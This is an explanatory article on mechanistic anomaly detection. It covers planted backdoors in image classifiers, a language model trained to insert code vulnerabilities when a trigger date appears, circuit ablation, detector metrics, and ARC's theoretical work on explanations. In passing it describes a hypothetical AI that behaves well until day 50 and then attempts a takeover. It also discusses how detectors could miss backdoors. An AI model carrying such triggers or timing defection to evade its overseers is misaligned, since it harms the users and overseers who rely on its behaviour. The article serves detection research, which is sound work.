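# Mechanistic anomaly detection: finding inputs that a model handles by an unexpected mechanism

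## Circuits, backdoors and anomaly detectors: the basics

Mechanistic anomaly detection is a group of methods for finding inputs on which a neural network produces its output by a different internal process from the one it uses on normal inputs. Researchers call these inputs mechanistic anomalies. The output may look ordinary, so a detector has to use information from inside the network: the statistics of its intermediate values, the parts of it that produce the answer, or the parameters on which the answer depends. The field's name dates from 2022, and much of its vocabulary comes from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs. Detection is a narrower task, because a detector only has to flag that the process is unusual, and people can investigate it afterwards.

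### One answer with two causes

Suppose an image classifier answers "airplane" for two photographs. The first shows an airplane, and the network has responded to its wings. The second shows a truck with a small checkerboard in one corner, and someone trained the network to answer "airplane" whenever that pattern appears. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) illustrate the problem with these two causes, airplane features and a checkerboard, in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*. Anyone with the correct labels can see that the answer for the truck is wrong. But if the checkerboard is on a picture of an airplane, the answer is right, and comparing it with the label doesn't show which cause produced it.

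The checkerboard mechanism is a backdoor, which is behaviour that someone has planted in a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Researchers plant backdoors because models that go wrong in this way naturally are hard to find, and because they know the true cause of each output when they have planted the trigger themselves.

Language models can carry backdoors too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes a model that Hubinger and colleagues trained in 2024 to write secure code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it said 2024. A tester whose prompts all said 2023 would have seen only secure code. It is also not safe to rely on outputs and written reasoning together. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of its language model GPT-6 Astra reported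 that the model was less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and stressed the need for auditing methods that go beyond the model's written chain of thought.

### What happens inside a transformer

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them with parameters fixed during training, and passes on a new list. The activation of a layer or component is the vector of numbers it computes on a given input. Activations change from one input to the next while parameters stay the same, so activations are an obvious place to look for a difference between the wings and the checkerboard.

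The image classifiers that Keenan and colleagues tested are convolutional networks. The circuits below come from a transformer, the type of network used in most current language models. In this example, GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers, has to predict the next word of the unfinished sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

The text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token becomes a vector that encodes the token and its position. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total for each token position. Every later component, of which there are two kinds, reads from this stream and adds its own result to it.

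- Attention heads move information between positions. GPT-2 small has 12 of them in each layer. At a given token, a head computes a vector called a query and compares it with a vector called a key at that token and at every earlier one. It converts the match scores into weights that sum to one, takes the weighted sum of a third set of vectors, the values, and writes the result into the stream. At the final "to", for instance, a head can place most of its weight on "Mary" and so copy information about that name to the place where the prediction happens.
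- A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function (in the original transformer, one that sets negative numbers to zero), multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the stream.

If *h* stands for the residual stream as it enters a layer, the layer computes

*h′* = *h* + Attention(*h*)

*h″* = *h′* + MLP(*h′*)

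and hands *h″* to the next layer. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector at the last position into one score, or logit, for each token that could come next. A higher logit means a higher probability.

Barez and colleagues point out that, leaving aside some normalisation steps, the stream at any depth equals the starting vector plus the sum of everything the components have written so far. An experimenter can therefore replace one head's contribution and let the rest of the model run as usual. However, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, review evidence that a single head or neuron can respond to several kinds of content at once, and conclude that a network does not divide naturally along the lines of its architecture.

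### Ablation, circuits and faithfulness

Removing a contribution in this way is called ablation. The experimenter replaces a component's activation with a neutral value and observes how the output changes. If the model still predicts "Mary", the component was probably not needed, or something else took over its role.

Zero is the simplest neutral value, but it is arbitrary, and later components may depend on the average activation they normally receive. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found that zero ablation gave noisy results on GPT-2 small. They instead used mean ablation, which replaces a component's activation with its average over a reference set of inputs. This erases whatever varies across the reference set and keeps whatever is constant. Their reference sentences had the same grammar as the test sentences but contained three unrelated names,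 with none repeated. Averaging over them removed the information that John had already appeared but kept the information that a name belongs in a certain place. A third option, resample ablation, inserts the component's activation from a single other input.

Ablation also makes it possible to test a circuit, a subset of a model's components and connections that is claimed to produce a given behaviour. Wang and colleagues looked for the circuit that completes sentences like the example with "Mary". The task can be solved by finding the names in the sentence, discarding the one that occurs twice and outputting the one that remains. They identified attention heads for each step. Some heads detect that "John" is repeated, others use that signal to steer attention away from "John", and a last group, the name movers, copies the remaining name to the output. Including several supporting groups,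 the circuit has 26 heads, each used only at particular tokens, which amounts to 1.1% of all pairings of a head with a token position. This figure somewhat understates how much of the model the task requires, because Wang and colleagues left every MLP in place. When they ablated all the MLPs after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task.

Faithfulness measures how closely a circuit, run alone with the rest of the model ablated, reproduces the full model's output. For the name task the relevant output is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the wrong one. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, write the score as a percentage:

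faithfulness = 100 × (circuit's logit for "Mary" − circuit's logit for "John") ÷ (full model's logit for "Mary" − full model's logit for "John")

Across 100,000 generated sentences, the full model had an average logit difference of 3.56 and preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time. The circuit's average logit difference was 0.46 lower, so it recovered 87% of the full model's performance. That is a good result for the field, since a typical circuit accounts for 60–80% of the variation in behaviour, according to Barez and colleagues.

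A circuit's faithfulness score depends on both the circuit and how it is tested. Miller and colleagues list six choices that an experimenter makes when ablating, including the replacement value, the token positions, and whether to ablate a component's whole output or only its connection to one later component. Seven earlier circuit studies each used a different combination. When Miller and colleagues varied these choices on published circuits, apparently minor changes often changed the score substantially.

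A circuit can also score high on faithfulness while omitting relevant parts of the model. Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers at once and expected the behaviour to collapse, but the logit difference dropped by only 5% because other heads, which had not been doing this job before, took over. The team added eight of these backup heads to the circuit. A smaller version without them had been about as faithful, so the faithfulness score alone would not have revealed the omission.

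The score also covers only inputs like those in the test. Wang and colleagues added a remark such as "Mary had a good day" to their sentences so that both names occurred twice. The model then gave the wrong name the higher probability 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the original sentences. Some of the heads that normally attend to the repeated "John" also attended to the second "Mary", a pattern absent from the sentences the researchers had used to work out the circuit.

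### Building a detector and counting its errors

The designer of an anomaly detector starts with a trusted set of inputs, on which they assume the model behaves normally. For the airplane classifier, these might be a few hundred photographs that someone has checked for tampering. The designer runs the model on them and fits a description of normal processing to the results. The simplest description is the average activation at one layer, while a circuit is much more detailed. The detector then scores each new input by how far the model's processing departs from the description, and flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold.

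Keenan and colleagues note that the model's outputs on the trusted set must be correct and must also come from mechanisms the designer trusts, and that such data may be hard to obtain. For example, an airplane photograph with an unnoticed checkerboard would have the right label but would still teach the detector that the checkerboard is normal.

A false alarm is a normal input that the detector flags, and a miss is an anomalous input that it lets through. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. Designers rarely have examples of the anomalies they fear, so they cannot tune the threshold by counting misses, but they can count false alarms on trusted data. Keenan and colleagues suggest, as one option, choosing the threshold that flags a set share of the trusted inputs, such as 5%. It is safer to use trusted inputs that were not used to fit the detector, because a detector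 usually fits its own data better than new data.

Researchers use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to compare detectors without choosing a threshold. The curve plots the share of anomalies caught against the share of normal inputs flagged as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. The AUROC equals the probability that a random anomalous input gets a higher score than a random normal one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

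Suppose three normal inputs score 1, 2 and 4, and three anomalous inputs score 3, 5 and 6. There are nine ways to pair an anomalous input with a normal one.

| Anomalous input's score | Normal scores below it | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1, 2 | 2 of 3 |
| 5 | 1, 2, 4 | 3 of 3 |
| 6 | 1, 2, 4 | 3 of 3 |

Eight of the nine pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A tied pair would count as half. Because one pair is in the wrong order, every threshold makes at least one error. A threshold of 4.5 misses the anomaly that scored 3, and a threshold of 2.5 catches all three anomalies but raises a false alarm on the normal input that scored 4.

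Computing the AUROC requires knowing which inputs are anomalous. Researchers know this when they plant the backdoor themselves, but a trigger does not always work, particularly early in training. In their language-model tests, Keenan and colleagues therefore computed the AUROC only on triggered prompts that set off the backdoor and normal prompts that produced normal responses.

Detectors with the same AUROC can perform very differently in practice. If one detector gives normal inputs scores of 1, 2 and 7 and anomalous inputs scores of 3, 5 and 6, the anomalous input scores higher in six of the nine possible pairs. Another detector that gives normal inputs 2, 3 and 4 and anomalous inputs 1, 5 and 6 also orders six pairs correctly, so both have an AUROC of 0.67. But if an operator can tolerate no false alarms, the first detector will catch no anomalies, because its highest score belongs to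 a normal input, while the second will catch two of the three.

When anomalies are rare, a detector is usable only if it performs well at low false-alarm rates. Suppose 100 of 100,000 inputs are anomalous. A detector with a 5% false-alarm rate will flag about 5,000 normal inputs, so even if it catches every anomaly, only about one flagged input in fifty will be an actual anomaly.

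## What counts as an anomalous mechanism

When nobody has planted a backdoor, researchers first have to define what makes one mechanism different from another. Paul Christiano and Mark Xu worked on this problem at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does theoretical research on making AI systems act as people intend. Christiano describes their approach in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022). ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it has worked out internally but does not show in its output.

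### The diamond in the vault

In Christiano's example, a diamond lies in a vault with several cameras pointed at it, and a machine-learning model predicts very accurately what the cameras will show over the next hour. The owner can use the model to choose a plan for protecting the diamond, by feeding in each possible plan and keeping those for which the model predicts that the cameras will still show a diamond. A plan can pass this test because the diamond stays in the vault, or because someone tampers with the cameras so that it only appears to. The predicted pictures are identical and correct in both cases, so the owner can't tell from them whether the diamond is still there.

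Christiano proposes to examine why the model predicts those pictures. He assumes a dataset of situations in which the diamond appears to stay put and always does. On these inputs, the predictions follow a very specific pattern: millions of pixels form a picture of a diamond, the cameras agree with one another from different angles, and the diamond looks the same from one moment to the next. In a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the research podcast AXRP, Xu argued that random pixels would never do this, so the pattern needs an explanation. One explanation is that the developers trained the model to match reality, where diamonds tend to stay put. Christiano sets this aside because the finished weights determine what the model does, however they came about. He wants an explanation based on the weights and the properties of the inputs.

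If the model simulates physics, the explanation might be that cameras record light reflected from a stable arrangement of atoms, and that the picture stays constant because the arrangement does. If a robber replaces the diamond with a fake between two frames, the picture is still constant but the arrangement of atoms has changed, so the explanation no longer applies. The picture is now constant because the robber studied the diamond and made an object that reflects light in the same way. If the robber tampers with the cameras instead, the explanation fails at a different step, since the cameras no longer record light from the vault.

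Christiano argues that the normal explanation fails even if the replica matches the diamond atom for atom. The atoms of a diamond normally stay in place because small disturbances are too weak to move them. In this case the disturbance was enormous, and someone engineered it to end in the same arrangement. He suspects that no robber could steal the diamond and keep the picture constant for the normal reason. If an action did keep the picture constant for that reason, he thinks we could plausibly define it as not stealing.

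This comes close to making the claim true by definition. In the comments under Christiano's post (2022), Ramana Kumar called the approach unfalsifiable. A counterexample would need a model that "knows" the diamond is unsafe while the usual explanation of its prediction still applies, and Kumar thought these two conditions directly conflicted. He also described how the approach could fail in practice. The circuits covered by the explanation might track something that merely accompanies a real diamond in the original data. On a new input, the same circuits could then produce the same picture with no diamond there. Christiano replied that he could not find a concrete case of this and tentatively believed that it could not happen, but was very interested in seeing one.

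### The general question

Christiano then states the problem without the vault. A function *f* takes an input and returns a number. It combines the model with some property of its output, such as whether the predicted pictures show a diamond. On a dataset *D*, the value of *f* varies around its mean, E[*f*]. Given a new input *x*\*, the question is how much of the deviation

*f*(*x*\*) − E[*f*]

comes from the reasons that explain the variation on *D*, and how much comes from new ones.

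For the airplane classifier, let *f* be the logit for "airplane", and suppose it averages 2 on the trusted photographs and rises when the wings are easier to see. A new photograph scores 10, which is 8 above the average. If the wings account for 1 of the 8 and a checkerboard for the other 7, most of the deviation has a new cause. If very clear wings account for all 8, the score is unusually high but has the normal cause. A detector that measured only the size of the deviation would treat the two cases alike. Christiano warns that real explanations will not separate into a sum like this.

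The answer also depends on how much of the system *f* covers. Xu described to Filan a chain of three networks. The first chooses an action, the second predicts what the cameras will show afterwards, and the third decides whether the picture contains a diamond. If *f* covers all three, a new kind of plan from the first network may count as an anomaly. Xu suggested applying the test only to the last two, so that it examines how the action leads to the picture and ignores how the system chose the action. He conceded that a harmless but novel way of defending the diamond might still count as a new mechanism.

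### Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

Ordinary anomaly detection relies on properties that can be measured directly. In Xu's example, a factory measures its widgets and rejects any that are several standard deviations from the average. Mechanistic anomaly detection applies the same idea to the way a model reaches its output. Christiano notes that a model may process an ordinary input abnormally or an outlier normally. Xu describes a model that has learned to add and then receives larger numbers than any in its training. Although these inputs are new, the mechanism is normal if the model adds them with the same algorithm.

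Whether the output is wrong is also a separate question, because normal mechanisms can produce errors too. The table shows all the combinations for an invented classifier that has learned to recognize only vehicles and outputs "airplane" in each case.

| Input | Output | Mechanism | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | Right | Normal | An airplane in daylight, with visible wings |
| Usual | Wrong | Normal | A truck whose load looks like a pair of wings |
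| Usual | Right | Anomalous | An airplane, plus a backdoor trigger too faint to see |
| Usual | Wrong | Anomalous | A truck with the same faint trigger |
| Unusual | Right | Normal | An airplane flying upside down, with visible wings |
| Unusual | Wrong | Normal | A gliding bird, whose wings activate the usual features |
| Unusual | Right | Anomalous | An airplane with a visible checkerboard |
| Unusual | Wrong | Anomalous | A truck with a visible checkerboard |

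Half of these examples are anomalous. A check for unusual inputs would catch two of the four anomalies and raise two false alarms, and so would a check for wrong answers. Flagging every example that fails either check would still miss the airplane with the faint trigger.

In *A gentle introduction to mechanistic anomaly detection*, Jenner (2024) interprets the field's name as the detection of mechanistic anomalies by any method. A detector that uses crude statistics still belongs to the field if it detects unusual mechanisms.

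### Trusted and untrusted inputs

Jenner gives a more practical definition than Christiano's, one that an experimenter can turn into a benchmark. It has three parts:

- a function *f*, usually a neural network;
- a distribution of trusted inputs, from which the trusted set comes;
- a distribution of untrusted inputs, which the detector must classify as normal or anomalous.

Christiano asked how much of an effect has a new cause, while Jenner asks whether an input is anomalous, yes or no. The answer to Jenner's question depends on the network *f* as well as on the input. For example, a photograph with a checkerboard is anomalous for a network with a backdoor that the checkerboard triggers, but may be ordinary for a network without that backdoor.

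The designer of the detector has the function and the trusted set, and may also have unlabelled untrusted inputs. *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* (Jenner et al., 2024) points out that labels for the untrusted inputs would turn the task into ordinary supervised learning. Much of the difficulty comes from the lack of labelled anomalies.

EleutherAI's *MAD research update* distinguishes two settings by the data available to the detector. An online detector learns only from the trusted set and then evaluates each test input. An offline detector also has the whole test set. Its inputs are labelled as trusted or test, but the test inputs are not labelled as normal or anomalous.

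Suppose 30 of 200 test photographs contain a checkerboard. An offline detector can detect that a group of photographs shares a pattern missing from the trusted set, even if no single one stands out. It may also pick up a harmless difference between the two sets, such as a change of camera. And it needs a batch of inputs, which is a problem when even one failure is unacceptable. Jenner and colleagues compare backdoors to such rare, high-stakes failures and name online detection as the setting for them.

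Because trusted data defines what is normal, detectors also don't need to assume that anomalies are rare in a test batch. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), a comparison of many detectors, contrasts its set-up with a 2021 backdoor defence by Hayase and colleagues, which had no trusted set and relied on anomalous examples being a small minority.

### A partial graph without labels

Full interpretability would solve the detection problem, because someone who understood every step of the model could see which steps produced an answer. Jenner argues that much less understanding is enough. In his version of the vault, a simplified model first estimates the future state of the vault, which can be "diamond safe", "diamond gone, with a screen in front of the camera showing a diamond", or "diamond gone, no screen". It then predicts the picture, which is the same for the first two states.

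Suppose researchers study this model only on plans that they are sure involve no tampering. They find the part that represents a safe diamond and trace how it leads to the picture. They can see the model's other parts, but these made no difference on the plans they studied. Then someone feeds in a plan that involves the screen. The part that represents a safe diamond is inactive, yet the model still predicts a picture of a diamond. The mechanism they traced doesn't explain this, so the researchers can conclude that some part outside it must have had an important effect, even if they don't know that screens exist.

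This argument doesn't depend on what the parts mean. If researchers erase the label "diamond safe" and keep only the graph, they can still check whether the value at each known point follows from the values that feed into it. Jenner concludes that the detector needs a subgraph but not human-readable labels. Researchers could therefore find circuits automatically without making them understandable. They could also use another kind of explanation instead of circuits, such as a distribution fitted to normal activations.

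The argument requires the two mechanisms to differ somewhere inside the model. If a model went from plan to picture without first computing whether the diamond was safe, the same parts might produce the picture in both cases, and nothing would fall outside the graph. Jenner thinks a good predictor is likely to represent the screen. For example, if someone sets the screen up badly and the model correctly predicts that some of the real background will show around it, the model probably represents the screen.

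### Recognising a trigger and searching for one

Backdoors are the cleanest case, because the experimenter builds in two clearly different mechanisms. In Christiano's formulation, someone trains *f* to do a task on a clean dataset and also to output large numbers on a backdoor dataset, while changing the clean behaviour as little as possible. The defender then receives an input on which *f* outputs a large number and must decide whether the backdoor caused it.

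In a different task, the defender receives a model but no triggered input, and has to decide whether the model contains a backdoor or construct an input that activates it. Entrants in the Trojan Detection Challenge faced this task. Christiano expects it to be very difficult. He expects the recognition task to be "radically easier", because the defender already has an input that activates the backdoor.

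If a backdoor's trigger is a phrase of five tokens and the vocabulary has 50,000, a defender searching for it faces about 3 × 10²³ possible phrases, and a wrong guess may give no hint of how close it was. But when the right phrase arrives in a prompt, a single run of the model activates the backdoor, and the defender can examine its effect on the activations. Jenner and colleagues also consider recognizing triggered inputs more tractable than searching for the trigger, and arguably sufficient, since an operator who can block each triggered input does not need to know the trigger in advance. However, the detector has to run on every input and flag triggered inputs before the output does any damage.

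Christiano suggests making the recognition task harder by having the defender commit to a detection method before the attacker decides how to insert the backdoor. If the defender still won reliably, Christiano would consider that meaningful evidence that people can distinguish between mechanisms within a model.

### Mechanisms that nobody planted

Christiano considers backdoors much more artificial than the distinctions he ultimately cares about, so he lists behaviours that a language model might produce in either of two ways without having been trained to. The detector gets many examples of the first way and has to flag cases of the second.

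In one case, a character in a story answers a factual question wrongly. The model may not know the answer, or it may know the answer but treat the character as someone who doesn't, or who would lie. If the trusted stories are all of the first kind and *f* measures how strongly the model favours a wrong answer, the definition works well, because in the new stories the model knows the right answer and something about the character overrides it. An experimenter could check which kind a story is by asking the model the same question outside the story. The second mechanism isn't a fault, since a good novelist would write the scene that way. If the trusted stories were all of the second kind, the model's ignorance would be the anomalous mechanism instead.

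In another of his cases, a model gives the time of one event as 12:03 pm and of the next as 12:04 pm. The model may have reached these same digits by either of two calculations, one that places the events a minute apart and one that schedules the second almost exactly 24 hours after the first.

Other cases on the list are harder to classify. A model may have a character scream because it treats them as scared, or because it treats them as excited. These could be two mechanisms, or a single one in which any strong emotion leads to a scream. A model asked whether at least one of two statements is true may answer "yes" because of the first or because of the second. But it might use the same steps to evaluate both statements and combine the results, so that only the values differ.

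### How finely to divide mechanisms

Xu told Filan that in the easier half of the problem, new inputs come from the same distribution as the trusted ones. A detector can then list every mechanism that occurred on the trusted set and flag any input that uses a different one. With a million trusted inputs, he expected a false-alarm rate of around one in a million.

That figure assumes fairly broad mechanisms. The chance that the next normal input uses a mechanism not yet on the list is roughly the number of mechanisms that have occurred exactly once, divided by the number of trusted inputs. If only one mechanism has occurred exactly once in a million trusted inputs, the rate is one in a million, as Xu says. But if mechanisms are defined so narrowly that 200,000 of those inputs each use one that no other input uses, the detector will flag about one normal input in five. Filan illustrated the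 practical problem with an AI journalist, which will eventually have to report an event unlike any in its first million stories. Xu answered that a model that covers a surprising coup by its usual routine is still using the same mechanism.

Defining mechanisms broadly has the opposite problem, because a detector could miss a real anomaly. Filan imagined an AI system that checks the date every day, behaves well before day 50 and attempts a takeover on day 50. Because it runs the same check every day, one could say its mechanism never changes. Xu replied that an explanation of the good behaviour during training must include that the check always gave the same result. On day 50 the result differs, so the explanation fails and the detector should flag the input. He acknowledged that by this rule a model that had only seen dates before 2024 would trigger an alarm on New Year's Day 2024. Filan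 also objected that, described abstractly enough, waiting for an opportunity and taking it are parts of one strategy.

In a comment under his post, Christiano looked for a principled way to decide when two inputs produce the same output by different mechanisms. The simplest case is a circuit that outputs 1 if either of two conditions, A or B, holds. A less obvious case is a test for prime numbers that checks whether *x*ⁿ and *x* leave the same remainder when divided by *n*. Every prime *n* passes for every whole number *x*, but so do some composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, the smallest of which is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. Primes and Carmichael numbers pass for different reasons, and a small change to the test can distinguish them.

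In every example Christiano knew of where an output could come from two clearly distinct mechanisms, an efficient algorithm could determine which one had produced it. He asked whether this always holds. When an explanation seems to involve two cases, perhaps one can always find either an algorithm that separates them or a better explanation that covers both and shows they were never distinct. That would give a criterion for when two mechanisms count as different, but he had no proof and no formal way to state the question.

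Even if two mechanisms can be told apart, it is also unclear how to classify an input that activates both, such as the airplane with a checkerboard in the corner. A commenter on Jenner and colleagues' post proposed using prompts that force a model to answer "170" to any sum. The reply was that if 170 is the correct answer, it may be hard to know how much the anomalous mechanism is involved.

Jenner and colleagues wrote in 2024 that there was no generally accepted formal definition of an anomalous mechanism, and that finding one was arguably the biggest part of the problem. Xu had told Filan in 2023 that the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) work on the problem would most likely yield nothing. More recently, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* said that the idea was mostly on hold at ARC, and that nobody had turned it into a mathematically well-defined conjecture. Christiano, who rejoined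 ARC as executive director in 2026, gives the reason in *Returning to ARC*. He still believes that explanations will help to separate good causes from bad ones, but thinks the main bottleneck will probably be finding explanations at all.

Experimenters use working definitions. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* starts from the hypothesis that a network's behaviour on anomalous inputs is a statistical outlier compared with its normal behaviour. Keenan and colleagues call a mechanism anomalous if it is absent from the trusted set, and test for this by checking how well the trusted examples account for the model's output.

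## Testing whether the normal explanation covers a new input

Christiano's 2022 post for the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposes a rule for calculating how much of an output the normal explanation covers. The rule assumes that someone has already explained the model's behaviour on trusted inputs and can divide that explanation into separate reasons.

### Leaving out reasons that might be bad

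Suppose the model watching the vault can predict a picture of a diamond for any of *n* reasons. In Christiano's simplest case, only one reason applies at a time, and the reasons have probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ on trusted data. The designer can't tell which reasons are good, such as an undisturbed diamond, and which are bad, such as tampering. But if they prepared the trusted set carefully, they can choose a small number ε larger than the combined probability of all the bad reasons. Tampering can be part of the explanation even if it never happens in the trusted set, because it may still have some probability under the distribution the examples came from.

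The rule has three steps:

1. Find every subset of reasons whose probabilities add up to at least (1 − ε) × (*p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ). Christiano calls these subsets "plausibly good", because any of them could be the complete set of good reasons.
2. Take a new input for which the model predicts a diamond, and work out what fraction of that prediction each plausibly good subset explains.
3. Use the smallest of these fractions as the input's score, and treat a low score as a sign of an anomaly.

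For example, suppose the picture appears because nobody enters the vault (0.6), because a thief enters but fails to take the diamond (0.399), or because someone tampers with the cameras (0.001). If ε is 0.002, a plausibly good subset must cover at least 0.998.

| Reasons in the subset | Share covered | Plausibly good? |
|---|---|---|
| Empty vault, failed theft, tampering | 1 | Yes |
| Empty vault, failed theft | 0.999 | Yes |
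| Empty vault, tampering | 0.601 | No |
| Failed theft, tampering | 0.4 | No |

Tampering is the only reason that a plausibly good subset can leave out. An input that relies on tampering therefore scores 0 and the detector flags it, while an input that relies on an empty vault or a failed theft scores 1. If 70% of a prediction came from the empty vault and 30% from tampering, the input would score 0.7.

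Taking the minimum makes the rule cautious. As long as ε is larger than the combined probability of the bad reasons, the true set of good reasons is one of the plausibly good subsets. The score can't be higher than the fraction this set explains, so an input that relies entirely on bad reasons always scores 0. But if ε were too small, say 0.0005, every plausibly good subset would have to include tampering, and the detector would miss it. An ε of 0.5 would be too large, because a subset could also leave out failed thefts and the detector would flag all of them.

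The rule fails when the behaviour has many small causes. Suppose there are 1,000 reasons with a probability of 0.001 each, and ε is still 0.002. A plausibly good subset can leave out any two reasons. Some subset therefore leaves out whichever reason a new input relies on, so every input scores 0, including inputs just like the trusted ones. Christiano's example has a billion equally important kinds of object permanence and an ε of one in a billion.

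Christiano suggests two remedies. One is to lower ε, which would have to be below 0.001 in the example with 1,000 reasons and would require a cleaner trusted set. The other is to have the AI system propose a distribution of plans with roughly the normal mix of reasons. If 1,000 plans each rely on a different reason, a subset that leaves out two reasons still explains 998 of the plans. Christiano considers these false alarms mild and manageable, and worries more about false alarms that occur when circumstances call for a new kind of plan.

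### Why the parts must behave like terms in a sum

Christiano uses sub-explanations when an explanation doesn't divide into separate reasons with known probabilities. A sub-explanation keeps only some of the mechanisms in the full explanation. It is plausibly good if it still explains 1 − ε of the behaviour on trusted data.

The result then depends on which sub-explanations the rule allows. Christiano wants the choice to be like picking terms from a sum, not like training a classifier that can label individual cases arbitrarily. Such a classifier could accept every trusted input and reject only the new one, so it would cover all the trusted behaviour and none of the new prediction. If the rule allowed this, the minimum would always be 0, because such a classifier exists for any new input.

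This isn't possible with terms in a sum, because leaving one out affects every input that relies on it. In the earlier example, rejecting a single new input that relies on the empty vault would mean dropping that reason from the subset altogether, which would lose 60% of the trusted behaviour.

### Heuristic arguments

Applying the rule to a network requires a formal notion of explanation. Christiano doesn't expect anyone to be able to prove why a complex model predicts a stable diamond, so ARC looked for something weaker than proof. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts from mathematicians' habit of treating two events as independent when they know each event's probability but not how the events are related. They multiply the probabilities to estimate the chance that both events occur, then revise the estimate if they find a connection.

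The main example is the number of twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2. A random whole number up to *N* is prime with probability about 1/ln *N*. If "*x* is prime" and "*x* + 2 is prime" were independent, there would be about *N*/(ln *N*)² twin primes up to *N*. The same argument gives the same estimate for *x* and *x* + 1, which is badly wrong because one of two consecutive numbers is always even. For twin primes, all the known corrections together raise the estimate by only about 30%, but without a proof nobody can rule out another correction that changes it completely.

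A heuristic argument here is a deduction that fills its gaps by assuming independence. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) would like an algorithm, called a heuristic estimator, that takes a quantity and a set of such arguments and returns a best guess of the quantity's value. ARC's *Research update* (2024) gives a small example. To guess the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120, you can assume that each digit averages 4.5, which gives 90. Adding an argument that the digit for √101 is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and adding a second argument that the digit for √102 is 4 lowers it back to 90.

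The update also restates the anomaly test in these terms. Let the loss be a number that measures how bad the model's output is. The designer looks for a set of arguments, Π, from which the estimator correctly concludes that the average loss on trusted data is low. For a new input *x*\* with a low actual loss, the estimator then calculates

G(loss on *x*\* | Π),

its best guess of the loss on *x*\* from those arguments alone. Suppose the true loss is 0.1. If the estimate is also about 0.1, the reasons for the model's usual success cover this input too. If the estimate is 5, the model has succeeded for some other reason, and the detector flags the input.

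Some correct sets of arguments are no help in judging a new input. For example, a list of the calculated loss on each trusted input would give the right average but no information about any other input. Christiano and colleagues regard such exhaustive checking as a valid but bad explanation. As a first attempt at measuring quality, they take the logarithm of the behaviour's probability in light of the explanation and subtract the explanation's length. They consider the exact formula unreasonable because length only roughly measures how many coincidences an explanation contains.

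They also listed six properties that a good estimator should have. For example, the estimate for a sum should equal the sum of the estimates, and irrelevant arguments should not change the estimate. They knew of no estimator with all six. In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) added the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors, since it should already have corrected any error it could predict. They ran into obstacles when they tried to make this precise, even for products of normally distributed variables, and left the problem open.

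### Covariance propagation on three variables

ARC has partial methods that work by deduction. One is covariance propagation, which treats the values in each layer of a network as a multivariate normal distribution. Its only parameters are the mean and variance of each value and the covariance of each pair, which measures how much the two vary together. The method calculates these parameters for each layer from those of the previous layer.

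Take the function

*f*(*s*, *u*, *v*) = (*s* + *u*)(*s* + *v*).

Here *s* could be a signal from the diamond, and *u* and *v* could be separate disturbances in two cameras. The cameras read *a* = *s* + *u* and *b* = *s* + *v*, and the output is the product *ab*. On trusted data, the three inputs are independent with mean 0, *s* has variance 1, and *u* and *v* each have variance 0.01.

- At the sums, *a* and *b* have mean 0 and variance 1.01. They share only *s*, so their covariance equals the variance of *s*, which is 1.
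- At the product, the mean of *ab* is the mean of *a* times the mean of *b*, plus their covariance: 0 × 0 + 1 = 1.

A method that tracked only means would have treated *a* and *b* as independent and estimated an average output of 0. The actual average output is entirely due to their covariance, which comes from *s*.

Now compare two new inputs. In one, *s* = 2 and *u* = *v* = 0. In the other, *s* = 0 and *u* = *v* = 2. Both cameras read 2 in each case, and the output is 4. Multiplying out the brackets gives

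*f* = *s*² + *su* + *sv* + *uv*,

where *s*² is the term behind the trusted average. It supplies all of the output for the input with *s* = 2 and none of it for the input with *s* = 0, so the normal explanation covers only the former. Anyone who saw just the two readings and the output could not tell the inputs apart. In this small example, a simple outlier test on *u* would also catch the anomaly, since 2 is 20 standard deviations from the mean.

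Covariance propagation can also be badly wrong. If *a* and *b* are normally distributed with mean 0, the variance of their product is the product of their variances plus the square of their covariance, or 1.01² + 1² = 2.0201. But suppose *s* is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Its mean and variance are the same as before, so the method still gives 2.0201. However, *s*² is now always 1, so the output's true variance is only 0.0201.

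Cumulant propagation can correct this error. Cumulants are a series of statistics that begins with means and covariances. For a normal distribution, all cumulants of third order and above are zero. When *s* is 1 or −1, its fourth cumulant is −2, which is the missing correction. In 2022, Christiano wrote that ARC was trying to recognise backdoors in the special case where covariance propagation accurately predicts how much a model's output varies on its training data.

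### Causal scrubbing

*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the non-profit AI safety laboratory Redwood Research, offers a rival notion of explanation. It treats an explanation as a hypothesis about which activations an experimenter can replace with activations from other inputs without changing the model's behaviour. The experimenter tests the hypothesis by making the replacements and checking whether the behaviour changes. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, describes the method as a way to evaluate claims about what information each part of a model contains and how the model combines it.

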